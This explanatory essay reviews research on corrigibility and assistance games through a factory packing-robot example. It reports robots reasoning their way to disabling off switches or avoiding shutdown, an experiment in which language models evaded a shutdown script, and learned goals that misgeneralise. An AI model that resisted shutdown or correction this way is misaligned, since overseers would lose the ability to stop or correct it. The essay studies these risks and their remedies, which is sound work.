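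Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose a useful action to propose. The researchers find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available. They also acknowledge that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

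The game also assumes that the robot and the person see the same situation. At the packing machine, however, a camera inside the mechanism might show the robot something the worker can't see, and she might have heard a noise that its sensors missed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption and finds new reasons for a robot to disable its off switch. A rational robot always defers to a better-informed person and never to a less-informed one. Yet giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to defer.

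### What if the robot's model of people is wrong?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that if people make mistakes, a robot that correctly infers what they want can do better than one that follows every order, but only if it sometimes disobeys. For instance, a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

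The proof depends on the robot having a good model of what people might want. If the packing robot's model includes only lost time and crushed cartons, the robot will treat an order to switch off the machine first as the worker's mistake.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but eventually did better than the robot that always obeyed. An engineer who is unsure whether workers care about noise should therefore include it in the robot's model.

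Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period. In their test, the robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked how well its model fit them. If the fit was poor, it kept obeying. This helped robots whose models were missing features and did little harm to the others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

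Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this approach fails when people need it most. Carey shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's reason to be *corrigible*, meaning to accept correction.

In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The programmers also have a 10% chance of getting a sign wrong. If they do, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. In 5% of cases this loses 50 points, which makes an average loss of 2.5 points across all cases, more than the highest possible score in the game.

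Telling the faulty robot to shut down doesn't help. It is uncertain about what the person wants but certain about the sign, so no instruction can change its belief about the sign. If programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which raises the average result to +0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid situations where people can shut it down, it will, and the expected loss returns.

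Carey also describes a fault that the trial period would miss. Suppose the packing robot's software records pressing the green button and the red button as the same action, "press button". The robot predicts the worker's orders perfectly during the trial, but once it acts alone, it always presses the green button.

He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module. The module resembles the separately certified controller that factories can already use to limit a robot's movements. A hard-wired emergency stop is mostly enough for an arm bolted to the floor, because the arm has few ways around it. It is less certain to work on a mobile robot that has hands and has watched people tape down switches.

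Carey thinks such a module could be part of an assistance game, so his objection is to relying on inference alone. *Human Control* (2023) supports him by giving conditions under which a robot in an assistance game is sure to shut down when it should. Among other things, the robot must know what the person has observed, and the person must never request shutdown unnecessarily. A busy factory is unlikely to meet either condition all the time.

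In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) defends assistance games by pointing out that a request to stop changes what a robot should believe about continuing. He compares the robot to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when he tells it to.

The dented carton shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the worker judges correctly 90% of the time and tells the robot to stop. A robot that was 80% confident should now put the chance that the carton ought to go at

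(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

Throwing the carton away now has an expected value of about −11, so the robot should stop. But a robot that began 99% confident would still be 92% confident after the request, and would expect to gain 7.5 points by ignoring it. The reply therefore works for a robot with reasonable doubts, but not for an overconfident robot or for Carey's faulty one.

Thorstad's main concern is whether AI systems would resist shutdown to the point of causing a global catastrophe, and he thinks the evidence that they would is weak. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that a script was about to shut them down. Three of the models evaded shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but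 only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in the three models it tested by explaining exactly how to comply.

These results suggest that clear instructions matter a lot. An employer can't infer much about a robot from them, since the models controlled nothing physical and the instructions had to anticipate the problem. Thorstad also warns that some proposed remedies make systems less useful. For example, researchers have trained agents to have no preference about how long they operate, so an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, even if it could achieve far more in the long one.

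### Correcting a robot that is already helping

People usually correct a helper through what they do next, long before they try to switch it off. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show that this kind of correction can be impossible with a robot that only infers goals from behaviour.

A person and a robot take turns to build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both of the remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, so she puts a block at the side. This is the only sensible move for A, but it is also one of two sensible moves for B. If b is the probability that the robot gave to A beforehand, its new probability is at most

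2b / (1 + b)

If the robot started out 20% sure of A, her move raises that to only 33%. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her own block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of B. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, no move of hers can make it build A.

An assistance game restores her control. The robot infers that a block at the side means A, because if she had wanted B, she would have put the block on top to make that clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works from any starting belief, provided that each goal has its own move and the person loses nothing by using it. They also give an efficient way to check whether a task meets these conditions.

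The robot now treats her move as a message, which Milli and Dragan found risky when people are just doing their jobs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot still responds more readily to people's cues, even if its model of them is inaccurate. But someone who wanted B might put her first block at the side without thinking, and the robot would then become certain of A. The evidence for their reply is a proof and a calculated example, with no human participants. A real worker could also say "not there", which the game doesn't allow.

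The best behaviour is hard to work out for larger tasks because the robot has to plan for everything the person might want or do. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made the largest advance on this problem so far. Earlier studies usually had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, the goal is to build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Only the player, not the assistant, can see the plan.

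Their software trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of moves, using these predictions to estimate which would help most. For training, the researchers built a simulated player from recordings of five people. They added some planning because a player that only imitated people built more slowly than they do.

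The first two columns of figures come from tests with the simulated player, and the ratings come from real players:

| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | | |
| Trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | | | 4.0 |

The assistant also accepted corrections, although nobody had programmed it to. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

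This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals. However, the player has an exact plan, a misplaced block lowers the score by one point, and anyone can remove the block. A packing worker has no such plan, and some of the robot's mistakes would be permanent.

The way an assistant is rewarded can also turn help into competition. While trying a more standard learning method, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the player from building.

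In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient methods with guarantees for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair's reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. They also prove that guaranteeing a higher share in every such game is computationally intractable, so no efficient general method will make a robot an ideal helper at every job, though particular tasks can be much easier, as the four blocks show.

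### Harmful goals and conflicting ones

In an assistance game, the robot always tries to help the person and gives no separate weight to anyone else's wishes. If the packing worker is behind on her target and wants to tape down the guard switch, a robot that correctly inferred this and tried to maximise her reward might help her do it. It would give weight to her colleagues' safety only to the extent that she did.

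She might not endorse this on a calmer day. A robot could try to serve what she would want on reflection, but that is harder to infer, because she isn't acting on it. It also gives the robot more room to overrule her based on its own theory about her.

A more practical approach is to give the robot limits that don't depend on the person's goal, and test whether it respects them. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for refusing unsafe orders. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People rate each response for qualities such as appropriateness, safety and trust.

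Understanding the purpose helps with the last response, because a robot that knows the supervisor wants the crate moved can reject the method without abandoning the goal. But people's ratings of a written scenario show only which refusals they approve of, not whether a robot would notice that the crate was too heavy.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether AI models recognise physically harmful or undesirable situations. It concerns dangers that depend on what things are, such as putting bleach in a drinking glass, which a robot could do without colliding with anything. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces the benchmark and uses it to compare several widely used models.

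The same paper proposes giving robots a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. The researchers have AI models derive the rules from examples of undesirable situations instead of writing them by hand. Software then amends the rules, which can make a model agree more often with the benchmark's answers. But a model can give the right answer about a described situation and still control a robot badly, so the benchmark tests only part of what an employer needs to know.

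Rules also don't settle conflicts between people whose wishes are all legitimate. Suppose the employer gains 60 points if the robot restarts the machine now rather than in five minutes. The worker loses 10 points because she has to rush, and a cleaner behind the machine loses 40 because the noise is painful. A robot that adds up the points gets +10 and restarts the machine, while one that counts votes waits, because two of the three people are better off waiting. If the robot's model leaves out the cleaner, the total is +50 and restarting seems clearly right.

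These three people's behaviour doesn't show which method is fair. In their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups with competing objectives to future work. The off-switch result covers only the person whose reward the robot is maximising. If the robot serves the employer and the cleaner presses stop, the robot learns something about the cleaner's wishes but perhaps nothing about the employer's. Employers should therefore make the stop button work for everyone, whatever the robot has inferred.

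*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a robot in an assistance game is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but never about whether her values fit a utility function at all. In the earlier example, engineers gave an injury a penalty of a million points, and the robot kept using the switch. If the chance of injury were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, skipping the switch would lose 10 points on average and save 20, so the robot would skip it. The worker may think that nobody should make this trade, however much it saves. Engineers can add her view as a fixed rule, but the robot wouldn't discover it by adjusting the size of the penalty.

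### The right goal in training, the wrong one afterwards

In the same 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare robots with employees. Employees have desires of their own, so their interests can differ from their employer's even if everyone knows what the employer wants. The researchers argue that a robot's goals differ from what people want only because engineers don't know the correct reward function. If engineers knew it, they could program it in.

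Later experiments showed that this isn't enough for systems that learn by trial and error. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system trained with the correct reward learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training, then pursues that goal competently in new conditions.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to avoid monsters and lava to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but missed the coin.

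More practice of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat experiment in which the agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. Its only reward was one point for getting the coin, which was exactly what the researchers wanted it to do. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so going right earned the same score as going for the coin.

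The packing robot could make the same mistake. Suppose engineers correctly reward it for doing what the worker wants, but in every training run she wants the machine running again at the end. The robot may learn to get the machine running rather than to do what she wants. If she later stops the machine for repairs, the robot may competently restart it. Engineers who inspected the reward function would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in what the policy learned from it.

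More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over just the rightmost 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Another approach is to let the agent keep learning in the new levels. The 2023 paper reports that its agent learned to go for the coin this way, without receiving any information about rewards in those levels.

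In both cases, the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. A factory engineer would have to guess which two things always went together in training and then separate them, for example by including machines that should stay off.

A robot could also learn the wrong lesson about accepting correction. If everyone who told it to stop during training wore a yellow safety vest, it might learn to obey only people wearing one, and ignore a visitor without a vest who shouted at it to stop.
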